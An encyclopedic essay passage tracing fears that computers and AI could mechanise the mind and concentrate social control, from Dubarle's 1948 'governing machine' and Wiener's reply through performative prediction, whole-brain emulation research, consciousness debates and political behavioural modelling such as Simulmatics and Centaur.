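# Mechanising the human mind and concentrating control of societies through AI and computer networks

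## The concern and its origin in early computing

Mechanisation of the mind means having a machine copy, predict, read or take over mental processes. For about as long as electronic computers have existed, some writers have feared that the people who owned them could use them to control everyone else. An early and unusually complete version of the argument appeared in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician. Wiener, an American mathematician, proposed a single science of control and communication for animals and machines in the book, which had been on sale for less than ten weeks. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that almost no machine that deserves the name of computer was yet running anywhere in the world, and none in France. Dubarle was reasoning from a handful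 of calculating machines to what their successors might do.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle's review, which Pièces et main d’œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, starts with calculation. A machine could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell needs to reach its target, while a skilled human calculator would need at least two days. Dubarle also listed machines that engineers had built or could foresee to let blind people read print by ear, search the world's libraries, aim anti-aircraft guns at a plane's future position, run a postal-cheque office, or beat an average player at chess. He wrote that all these machines gathered information and processed it into a result, which could be a decision as easily as a piece of knowledge.

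He then compared these machines with the nervous system. A calculating machine represents numbers by electrical pulses that are either present or absent, and nerve endings likewise either fire fully or not at all. Dubarle matched the machine's circuits to neurons, its relays to synapses, its local controls to ganglia, and its memory and programme to the central nervous system. He also thought machines could have a kind of madness, since a fault in the programme can make one do absurd work until somebody stops it.

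Dubarle then turned from single brains to crowds. Markets and public opinion show some statistical regularity. For example, a city's total bread sales change little from week to week, even though nobody can say whether a particular shopper will buy bread on Tuesday. Why not, Dubarle asked, build a machine that collects figures on production and trade and works out the most probable course of events, given average human psychology and the measures open to the government at that moment? Including those measures would make the machine a tool for comparing policies. Wiener (1954) omitted them when he translated the passage in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. His version instead has "quantities which it is possible to measure", which reduces the machine's role to monitoring.

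Dubarle used game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do, to get from forecasts to decisions. Wiener's sketch of a chess machine shows the method in its simplest form. The machine examines every legal possibility two moves ahead, scores the resulting positions by a fixed rule, and plays towards the most favourable one. Dubarle held that government is also a game, though one with many players and incomplete rules, and that a machine could find the state's best move, at least within limits. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player on every front and the only one able to coordinate all the separate decisions. Just by playing well, without violence, it could leave everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. For example, grain merchants might hold back their stock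 to raise the price. If the state had forecast this and already arranged imports, the merchants who held out would go bankrupt and those who sold at the planned price would survive.

Dubarle called this the *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, and it does not require a copy of a human brain. The comparison with nerves made the new devices easier to picture, but his political conclusion rests on forecasting how crowds will behave and searching for good moves. Showing that computers are quite unlike brains therefore does not answer his argument.

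Game theorists have since found a two-person case, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player can force cooperation merely by playing well. In each round, two players who both cooperate get 3 points apiece, two who both defect get 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the partner gets nothing. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that certain strategies let one player fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. A player using an extortionate strategy cooperates just often enough that the victim's best reply is always to cooperate, yet keeps most of the gain. In one version used in experiments, a fully compliant victim scores 1.907 points a round and the extortioner 3.727, and a victim who resists scores even less.

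People still resisted programs designed to extort them. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 German students play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what their opponent was. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortionate programs and in 68% against generous ones, so the generous programs earned over 18% more. Students who refused to cooperate with an extortionate program lost money, but they reduced its earnings by about 2.6 times as much.

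Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, then tested 256 students, varying whether they knew that they faced a computer and whether they played 500 rounds. When both conditions held, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred, and extortion earned 2.94 points a round against 2.26 for generosity. With either condition alone, extortion did no better than generosity. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. The result gives some small-scale support to Dubarle's dilemma and weakens the case for relying on human indignation to defeat it. But each student faced the program alone, with no way to leave or to organise with the others, and the payoffs never changed, whereas Dubarle did not believe that politics would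 ever be so stable.

### Forecasts that people can react to

Dubarle thought the governing machine was "perhaps fortunately" some way off. It would have to collect and process a huge volume of information quickly, which was already difficult. The deeper problem was that human games have incomplete rules, which change as people play, partly because each move creates a new situation and partly because the players respond to the results so far. He thought forecasts could stay stable under only two conditions. Either the mass of players must be sufficiently unaware of what is going on, in which case skilled players can exploit their unawareness and may organise it, or people must be willing to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders, who hold arbitrary privileges for the sake of a stable game. He feared that the century would end up choosing between endless turbulence and a world state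 that used deliberate injustice to secure the statistical happiness of the masses.

Dubarle's one example of changing rules was the American presidential election of the month before. Time reported the Gallup poll's last figures as 49.5% for Thomas Dewey and 44.5% for Harry Truman, but Truman won by 4.5 points. *Why Truman's 1948 upset is no template* (Campbell, 2024) reports that George Gallup and his rival Archibald Crossley both stopped polling in October, and that a third pollster, Elmo Roper, had announced in September that he would publish no more results. Brink News adds that Gallup and Crossley missed a decisive late swing to Truman. Gallup blamed undecided voters and supporters of a third candidate who came back to Truman at the end. The example is weaker than Dubarle needed, because it shows that old data mislead when people change their minds, but not that voters changed their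 minds because of the forecast.

Yet the effect Dubarle had in mind is real, and is called reflexivity. People change their behaviour in response to predictions about them, which can make the predictions wrong. If a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers will take that road and fill it. A prediction can also help to make itself true. A video site may put a clip at the top of the page because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, and the visitor then clicks because the clip is at the top. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone.

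Morgenstern was too pessimistic, at least in principle. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate's supporters grow lazy when the polls look good, so the candidate's vote share is 60% minus one-fifth of the published forecast. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 48%, and a forecast of 48% produces 50.4%, but a forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%. An accurate forecast must exist as long as the result responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. As the forecast moves from 0 to 100%, the result stays within that range, so the two must be equal somewhere.

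That proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists but gives no practical way to find it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplied one without assuming smooth reactions. A forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond can publish forecasts, watch what happens, and learn a partly randomised rule whose forecasts are right on average. More precisely, the forecasts count as valid if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero for every test c on a list, where x is what the forecaster knows about a person, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. Each test picks out a group, such as women over sixty who received a forecast above 0.7. With the best methods, the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves it.

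Perdomo also proved that forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be of very little use. Suppose pupils pass an exam half the time if their school forecasts even odds, and always pass if it forecasts success. If the school forecasts even odds for everybody, the forecast is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't distinguish between pupils, and half of them fail. A forecast of success would also have been accurate, and it would have caused every pupil to pass. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the model to people as they are, from steering, which means moving people to where the forecaster's errors are smaller or to where the forecaster would like them to be. Social control, the ability to make a population act as the controller wants, depends much more on steering than on learning.

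Dubarle's two conditions both prevent reflexivity, because people who do not know about a forecast cannot react to it, and people who have agreed to follow a leader do not want to upset it. These results add a third possibility, a forecast that everyone knows about and that already accounts for their reaction. Dubarle was therefore wrong that only ignorance or deference could stabilise prediction. But the theorems assume that the same forecast always produces the same reaction, and Perdomo's version also assumes that people cannot alter the information the forecast is based on. Both assumptions fail when people learn, organise or give false information on forms. The theorems therefore do not answer Dubarle's objection that the rules of the human game vary with time.

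Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the most a firm could change the average participant's behaviour or data through its choice of algorithm. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and the ability to personalise predictions increases it, while just two firms offering perfect substitutes have none. The model's users are rational and can leave for a rival, which the citizens of a state mostly cannot, and Dubarle's state was by definition the sole coordinator. Still, the comparison between monopoly and competition shows that the same forecasting system could give a great deal of power to a single owner and hardly any to one owner among several.

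Dubarle soon lost enthusiasm for the idea. In September 1950 he told readers of the journal *Esprit* that the means for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Triclot reads this as a deliberate effort to scale back promises that went too far beyond what the machines could do.

### Wiener's reply and Mumford's megamachine

By then, Wiener took the review more seriously than its author did. He quoted it at length in 1954 and replied that the governing machine was not frightening in itself, because it was far too crude to act with any purpose of its own. He thought the danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to increase their control over the rest. Leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. Wiener thought this had already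 begun. Both sides in the Cold War were applying game theory to strategy, and he wrote that each side had a sort of governing machine, in the form of a mechanical technique used by a machine-like group of men.

Wiener thought people's variety had protected them so far. The machine could not yet account for the vast range of probability in human affairs, and it could dominate only a society in which the statistical differences between individuals had disappeared. Variety does protect people against a machine that works with average psychology, as Dubarle's did, but it offers little protection against a system that makes a separate forecast for each person, because such a system uses the differences between people as its data. The finding that personalised prediction adds to the power to steer people supports this. Variety can also decline if people take their news, their forms and their rewards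 from the same few sources. Wiener also warned that a machine able to learn, and to make decisions based on what it had learned, would not necessarily decide as people would have done, or in a way they could accept.

In 1980 Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of France's college for senior civil servants, returned to the idea of a governing machine in a *Le Monde* article that Pièces et main d'œuvre also reprint. By then the worry was about records. France had 120,000 automated files, and the average French person appeared in two hundred of them. Kalfon wrote that such machines make the people who hold them more effective but not wiser, and that people always choose the questions.

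The American historian Lewis Mumford argued in *The First Megamachine* that the kings of the Pyramid Age had built a machine out of people: a hundred thousand workers with one narrow task each, a priesthood to supply knowledge, and a bureaucracy to carry orders down without alteration. He meant "machine" literally, because the arrangement met a standard engineering definition of a machine as a combination of specialised parts under human control that transmits motion and performs work. This "megamachine" was enormously strong but also fragile, because it ran only while its members accepted the royal command as beyond challenge, and a revolt broke it apart soon after the great pyramids were built. Mumford (1970) added in *The Myth of the Machine* that the modern version relies less on punishment and more on rewards. Michael Harrington (1968) objected that the theory "either asserts too little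 or too much". If it means that societies divide labour and arrange it in hierarchies, every historian knew that already, and if it means that rocket-building is the same thing as pyramid-building, it ignores how revolutionary the newer technology is. The objection is fair against the megamachine as a historical discovery, but it does not refute Mumford's point about fragility, which matters most for computers. A ruler who could replace the people in the machine with computers would depend on fewer people and need less obedience from them.

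### Four things that "mechanising the mind" can mean

Dubarle's examples already ran together several different achievements, and later writers have often done the same.

Copying a mental process means reproducing how it works. No everyday example involves a person, and the closest is software that lets a laptop run games written for a 1980s console by imitating the console's circuits. Brain emulation would imitate one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Predicting behaviour, by contrast, only requires getting the outputs right. A video site's ranking, for example, comes from a behavioural model, which forecasts what people will do from data about them and contains nothing that resembles their brains.

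Reading a mind means inferring a mental state from signals that the mind or brain gives off. A modest example is a headband that estimates its wearer's sleep stage from electrical activity on the scalp. This is a form of neural decoding, the inference of what someone perceives, says or thinks from recorded brain activity. Taking over mental work means doing it in the person's place, as a satellite navigator does when it picks the route. The driver is practising cognitive offloading, which means leaving remembering, reasoning or deciding to an outside tool. Wiener's group worked on an early example, a glove for deaf people that would split speech into frequency bands and pass them to the fingers as vibrations. With a vocabulary of twelve words, its best run produced six errors in eighty tries. Wiener described the device as moving part of the brain's filtering work to "an artificial external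 cortex".

Success in one of these does not imply success in another. A navigation system finds routes without predicting anything about the driver, and a ranking model can predict clicks without any information about what the viewer is thinking. A chess program that beats every human player shows that machines can take over a hard piece of reasoning, but it is not evidence that they can forecast an election.

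None of the four requires a machine to be conscious, in the sense of having felt experiences such as the taste of coffee or fear. The fear of control concerns cognition, the ability to reason, remember and decide, and a system can have some of it whether or not it feels anything. A program that picks out likely dissidents is just as dangerous to them if it feels nothing. Experience becomes important for a copied mind, because a copy that can suffer could be a victim as well as a tool. Dubarle used "consciousness" in a different sense when he wrote of paralysing the consciousness of the masses, meaning their awareness of what others were doing to them.

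The present discussion centres on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers take an enormous body of text, repeatedly hide the next fragment, and adjust billions of numbers inside the program until it gives the correct fragment a high probability. To write, the program picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training favours answers that people prefer or that pass some check, and a link to other software lets the model carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a computer program. A system first trained to predict text thus takes over mental work, and one model can draft a letter, summarise ten thousand complaints and guess how a certain kind of voter would answer a survey. Dubarle had imagined a separate device for each kind of job. Triclot observes that he missed the idea on which computing came to be based,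 the universal machine, which can do any of these jobs if someone gives it the right program. Language models extend that generality, since for many tasks the program is now a request in ordinary words.

### The argument in four premises

In its modern form the concern is a chain of four claims:

1. Machines can copy, predict, read or take over human mental processes, in at least one of these senses and well enough to matter.
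2. Whoever operates such machines gains control over populations, through prediction, persuasion, surveillance or force.
3. That control gathers in very few hands, and nobody else can check the people who hold it.
4. The resulting order lasts, because those who live under it can no longer change it. This is known as lock-in.

Dubarle argued for the first two premises and assumed the third, since his machine belonged to the state from the start. His doubt about changing rules applies to the step from the first premise to the second, which differs for each sense of mechanisation. Prediction gives control only if the forecaster can also steer people, can hide the forecast, or faces a public whose reactions stay the same. Reading thoughts would give control by exposing people who had kept their opposition to themselves. Taking over mental work gives control by letting rulers manage with fewer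 officials, soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, as Mumford's fragile megamachine suggests. The obstacles that Dubarle and Wiener described, changing rules and human variety, do not prevent this. They make people hard to forecast, but a ruler who no longer needs people's work has less need to forecast them.

The third and fourth premises are more about institutions than machines. The third depends partly on whether a single centre could run an economy by computer, and the fourth partly on whether a dictatorship could outlive its founders and its mistakes. Each premise presupposes the ones before it, so someone who gave each a 70% chance, granted the earlier ones, should give all four together about 24%. But all four premises are needed only for the worst case. If the first two hold and the third fails, many rival firms, parties and governments each have some power to steer people,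 but none dominates. If the first three hold and the fourth fails, a tyranny forms but eventually ends.

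## Copying a mind in a computer

Copying is the hardest of the four ways to mechanise a mind, and nobody has come close to doing it with a person. Researchers call the full version whole-brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs by any method, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal steps as the brain, down to a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

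### How an emulation would be made

Researchers would first record the activity of the living brain, because they need the recordings to tune and test the model. They would map its wiring after death. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces each nerve cell, or neuron, from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Mapping destroys the brain, so nobody could use this method to copy a person secretly, or to copy a prisoner and then release them.

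The map then has to become a set of equations. One of the simplest models treats a neuron as a leaky container. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage V, which drains back towards a resting level, and when V reaches a threshold the neuron fires and resets. In symbols, τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I. Here τ sets how slowly the voltage drains, and I is the sum of the incoming signals, each weighted by the strength of its synapse and counted as positive if the synapse excites the neuron or negative if it inhibits it. More elaborate models divide each neuron into compartments and follow the flow of ions through its membrane. A computer updates all the equations in small time steps, so that each neuron's firing becomes input for others.

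Finally, the model needs a body, which can be a robot or another program. Light, touch and taste have to become activity in the right sensory neurons, and activity in the neurons that control muscles has to become movement, which changes what the senses pick up.

A wiring map leaves out much of what the equations need. Electron microscopy shows which neurons touch, but very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires. The map also records the brain at a single moment, so it contains traces of what the animal had learned but not the rules by which its synapses would have kept changing. Nor does it show the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits respond. A hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same drop of sugar, though their wiring may be identical. Zanichelli and colleagues add hormones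 and the brain's non-neuronal cells to the list, and consider it unresolved which details a faithful copy needs.

Sceptics have a good example in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A companion essay to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 repeats their complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm, although biologists published its wiring in 1986. Models can now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour in a simulated body, which weakens the complaint, but the example is still a reason not to assume that a complete wiring map is close to a working copy of a mind.

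### From a fly to a human brain

The largest complete map is of a male fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) covers the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). Their team at Google worked on the project with the Janelia research campus for a decade. AI traced the neurons, but people still spent years checking and labelling their shapes.

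In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had run a map of a complete fly brain as a simulation and connected it to a virtual body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The simulated brain is a network of about 140,000 leaky neurons with roughly 50 million connections, based on an earlier map of a female fly. Every 15 milliseconds it exchanges signals with a simulated body that has 87 joints. When the virtual fly touches food, its taste neurons fire and the activity spreads through the network to the neurons that extend the mouthparts. Virtual dust on the antennae triggers grooming in a similar way. This is still a real result, because it shows that the wiring alone, even with very crude neurons, is enough to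 link some sensations to the right actions.

Most of the movement comes from somewhere else. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work the legs. A handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain tell those controllers how fast to go and when to turn, and the team chose by hand how much each should count. The visual signals hardly affect what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. That is a sensible shortcut, but under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition it makes much of the fly's behaviour a simulation. (Philip Shiu, who led the work on the brain model, belongs both to the Eon team and to the group that wrote the definition.)

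The largest detailed model of a mammal's cortex, the brain's outer layer, ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in November 2025. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The model divides each neuron into many compartments, which makes its cells far more realistic than Eon's. But the team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it is a generic mouse cortex, not a copy of any one animal's. The published run shows the cortex at rest.

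| | Neurons | Connections | Human neurons for each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | – | about 285 million |
| Eon's fly model | about 140,000 | about 50 million | about 614,000 |
| Male fly map | 166,700 | 125 million | about 516,000 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | almost 10 million | 26 billion | about 8,600 |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | over 100 trillion | 1 |

The human figure for connections comes from the McGovern Institute at MIT. The simulated mouse cortex is less of a copy than the simulated fly brain, even though the mouse looks closest to the human brain in the table, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that other groups have run networks approaching human scale with simplified neurons, mainly to test the hardware. Zanichelli's team estimates that a whole mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory.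 At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which is large but not absurd, so computing power is not the main obstacle.

Data is the main obstacle. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and only 104 of its neurons have been fully checked. Images of an entire human brain at the necessary resolution would fill at least two zettabytes, about two thousand times as much as for a mouse. Costs are falling quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, recalls a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, better AI had cut the cost of proofreading to roughly that of imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the summary published with their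 report, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human map at $86 billion. That is probably too low, because the human brain has about 30 million times the volume of a fly's but only half a million times as many neurons, so each human neuron requires slicing and photographing about sixty times as much tissue.

Recording living brains is harder to speed up. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, even in a worm. The record for a mouse is about a million neurons, around 1% of its brain. Physical limits may prevent near-full coverage in larger animals. Emulating a person would require working out how most of the cells behave from their structure alone, which nobody can yet do. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Better AI could shorten that time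 considerably by taking over the tracing and modelling, though it would still need measurements.

None of these models reproduces anything its particular animal had learned. This is the main gap between them and the feared use of mind copying for control, because a police state would want a particular person's memories and loyalties. A model of a standard fly that grooms when dusty has no such individual memories, and adding more neurons would not supply them.

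### Models trained on brain scans

Some projects with "brain" or "digital twin" in their descriptions do not attempt emulation. Stanford University launched the best known of these on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or around 140 hours each, to train an AI model of brain activity. The volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that, nine days after the launch, the team had not begun recruiting because it was waiting for ethics approval.

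Two machines will collect the data. A powerful magnetic resonance scanner measures blood flow, which rises where neurons are busy, at a resolution of about a millimetre. A wearable helmet senses the magnetic fields that neurons produce and can follow them from one millisecond to the next, but locates their source poorly. The mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contained about 16,000 identified cells, so one point in the scan can blend the activity of thousands of neurons. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that a model forced to match both kinds of recording and the volunteers' behaviour might capture finer detail than either machine can measure.

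That could improve predictions, but it is unlikely to recover anyone's wiring, because many different networks would produce the same blended signal. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that even recordings made inside the brain are often not enough to determine a single set of values for a model. If the Stanford team succeeds, it will have a system that forecasts how a brain will respond to a film or a task, which the institute accurately calls "a predictive model".

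Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model of this kind, trained on scans of more than 700 people. It predicts how the brain responds to videos, podcasts and text, including in people it has no data on. Meta calls it a digital twin of neural activity, but it can hardly be a copy of people whose brains it has no data on. A third project looks more like emulation, because it fits biological equations to individuals. In *Nearly 7,000 "digital twin brains" successfully built*, the science reporter Zhang (2026) describes how an international team tuned one model to each of 6,986 people's scans. But each model divides the brain into just 90 regions, and the team has yet to test whether the models can predict how a given person will change over time. Researchers want to use them to study dementia and ageing, for which 90 regions may be enough.

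### Whether a running copy would be conscious

A faithful emulation of a person would talk like that person and insist that it was conscious. Philosophers have long disputed whether it would be right. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever material produces it.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for applying this to experience in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. Your behaviour stays the same as they replace the rest, one by one, until the whole brain is silicon. If the final brain feels nothing, then experience either vanished at a single swap or faded along the way. If it vanished at a single swap, one cell made the difference between a full inner life and none.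 If it faded, there was a halfway stage in which you looked at a tomato, saw a washed-out pink, and sincerely reported a vivid red. You would have been wrong about your own experience even though your reasoning was sound. Chalmers thought it far more plausible that the experience stays as it was. He believes that the same organisation comes with the same experience as a law of nature, but not that physical facts logically guarantee consciousness.

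John Searle described the alternative in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As chips replace parts of your brain, you might find yourself going blind and try to say so, but hear your own voice calmly reporting what is in front of you. Chalmers replies that a horrified thought needs some brain activity to carry it, and the thought experiment assumes that all the activity is the same as before. Your panic at being unable to speak would therefore have to occur without any basis in the brain. This is a good answer, but it depends on the assumption that thoughts, unlike feelings, are determined by how the brain is organised.

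Searle's more famous objection is to the idea that running a program could be enough to produce a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man in a room who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside take his replies for those of a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle extended the case to a program that imitates a Chinese speaker's neurons, which the man runs by opening and closing water valves that stand in for synapses, and thought there was still no understanding. He also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The usual reply to the room is that the man is only one part of the system, and no single neuron understands Chinese either. The rainstorm example is also limited, because simulating some processes does reproduce them, as when a simulated calculator really adds. The dispute therefore depends on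 whether experience is more like rain or more like addition, and Searle assumes the answer his examples are supposed to establish.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A computer program is separate from the hardware, so it can run on another machine. The brain has no clean separation of this kind, because what a neuron does is tied to its metabolism and to keeping itself alive. Seth also links experience to the brain's constant work of predicting and regulating the state of the body. If Seth is right, Chalmers's first step fails, because no chip could do everything a living cell does.

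A functionalist can answer that an emulation could also simulate metabolism, in as much detail as affects how the brain works, and a body to regulate. Seth would reply that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. Seth's evidence shows that experience and life go together in every case we know of, but this could be either because life is necessary for experience or because animals are simply the only things so far with the right organisation. Chalmers's argument also has a gap when applied to emulation, because it concerns chips wired together like neurons, and an ordinary computer running a program is physically arranged quite differently. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, makes consciousness depend on that physical arrangement and implies that the chips might be conscious while the program would not be.

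All of this would be hard to settle by experiment, because an accurate emulation would give the same answers as the original whether or not it felt anything. The arguments for functionalism seem to me somewhat stronger than those for its rivals, but not by enough to justify treating a human emulation as a mere program.

### What a controller would gain from a copy

Suppose that a secret police force is investigating a dissident and wants to know who her friends are, which offer would tempt her, and what she would do if officers arrested her brother. The officers could question a conscious copy of her a thousand times, restoring it to the same starting state after each session. They could instead question a model that feels nothing but gives the same answers, equally often, to the same questions. If their decisions depend only on the answers, they would make the same decisions with either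 one, and any power those decisions bring would also be the same.

The thousand sessions would be much more useful than one long interrogation. A living prisoner learns from each question and grows suspicious, but a restored copy would not remember earlier sessions. The officers could therefore try a thousand approaches and keep the one that worked, much as Wiener's chess machine tries out moves before playing one. The dissident would not know about the sessions and could not react to them, which meets one of Dubarle's two conditions for a stable forecast. With present methods, though, she would have died before the copying began, and the copy could inform only on her friends. To forecast her own next move, the police would need either a scan that did not destroy her brain or a behavioural model built from her messages and movements.

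Functionalism doesn't rule out the second case. A functionalist would expect anything organised like her brain to have her experiences, but the model only has to match her answers to the questions the police care about, and it doesn't have to be organised like her brain. If it turned out that nothing unconscious could answer so well, the police would still want the conscious copy for its answers.

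In practice, whether a copy has the person's memories matters more than whether it has experiences. If the dissident never wrote down where she hid a list of names, a model trained on her messages can produce only a guess, but an emulation that preserved her memories could reveal the hiding place.

Blackmail is a harder case for the claim that consciousness is irrelevant to control. The police might threaten to torment the copy unless her brother cooperates. But the threat's success depends on whether he believes the copy can suffer, not on whether it can. Officers who thought they were torturing a person might refuse, so a regime would have reason to prefer the unconscious model, or to insist that its copies feel nothing.

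The two cases are morally very different. A conscious copy could suffer in all thousand sessions, and wiping its memory afterwards would not undo that. In the second case there is probably no victim inside the machine, but the dissident and her friends are wronged in both. People who are confident that computers will never be conscious may be right, and they have a reason not to worry about the copy, but they still have just as much reason to worry about the police.

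Besides giving access to memories, emulation would provide a workforce. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulated people, or "ems". Copying an em costs little, so employers make vast numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive humans. An em with a short job to do can split off a copy that ends or retires when the job is finished. Hanson describes a competitive market, but a dictator could use the same technology. A ruler who trusted one official could make ten thousand copies of her, each with her skills and, at first, her loyalties. The ruler could first test one copy with a staged bribe or coup, and make the rest only if it stayed loyal.

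Such an army would have weaknesses. The copies would start to diverge as soon as they had different experiences, and until then they would share the same flaws, so an argument that persuaded one to turn against the ruler might persuade thousands. Still, an army of copies would largely remove the weakness Mumford saw in the megamachine, its dependence on many separate people who might stop obeying.

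Emulation can also serve better ends. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could scale up trusted human thinking while more powerful AI is arriving. Both the good and the harmful plans depend on emulations being ready in time. Hanson assumed that they would come before other kinds of AI with human-level abilities, which now looks unlikely. Language models already do a great deal of office and technical work, and anyone can copy them as easily as any other file, so a ruler who wants to replace unreliable clerks does not need to wait for brain emulation.

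## Predicting what people will do

Nobody can yet emulate a person, but companies have been selling behavioural models to politicians since the time of Dubarle and Wiener.

### The Simulmatics Corporation

The Simulmatics Corporation opened in New York in February 1959 to help the Democrats win back the White House. Its president, Edward Greenfield, came from advertising, and Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, led the research. According to History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract from an article by the historian Jill Lepore, Pool's team collected election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952, and sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters. A campaign could then use the computer to estimate how each type of voter would respond to anything a candidate might do. The founders believed that with enough data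 and code they could simulate every human mind and direct it with targeted messages.

Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018) quotes the company's answer when Robert Kennedy asked whether his brother John should play down his Catholicism or confront the prejudice against it. According to the simulation, John had already lost most of the votes he would lose if the campaign turned bitter over religion, so confronting the prejudice would lose him few more.

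Kennedy won one of the closest elections in American history, and his campaign publicly denied using Simulmatics. Nobody knows whether the simulation made any difference, because the election can't be rerun without it. The company later sold its methods to advertisers and to the American military in Vietnam, but it was bankrupt by August 1970. Digital Trends concludes that it never really succeeded in its grand plans.

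The business has since revived. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) values Simile, which simulates individuals from long interviews, at $2 billion, and its rival Aaru, which simulates whole populations, at almost $1 billion. Aaru got the 2024 American presidential election wrong, but campaigns are still interested. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

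### Training a model on choices

One modern method is to train a language model on records of people's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments in ordinary English, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees what each choice pays. Centaur takes in the instructions and the choices so far, and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

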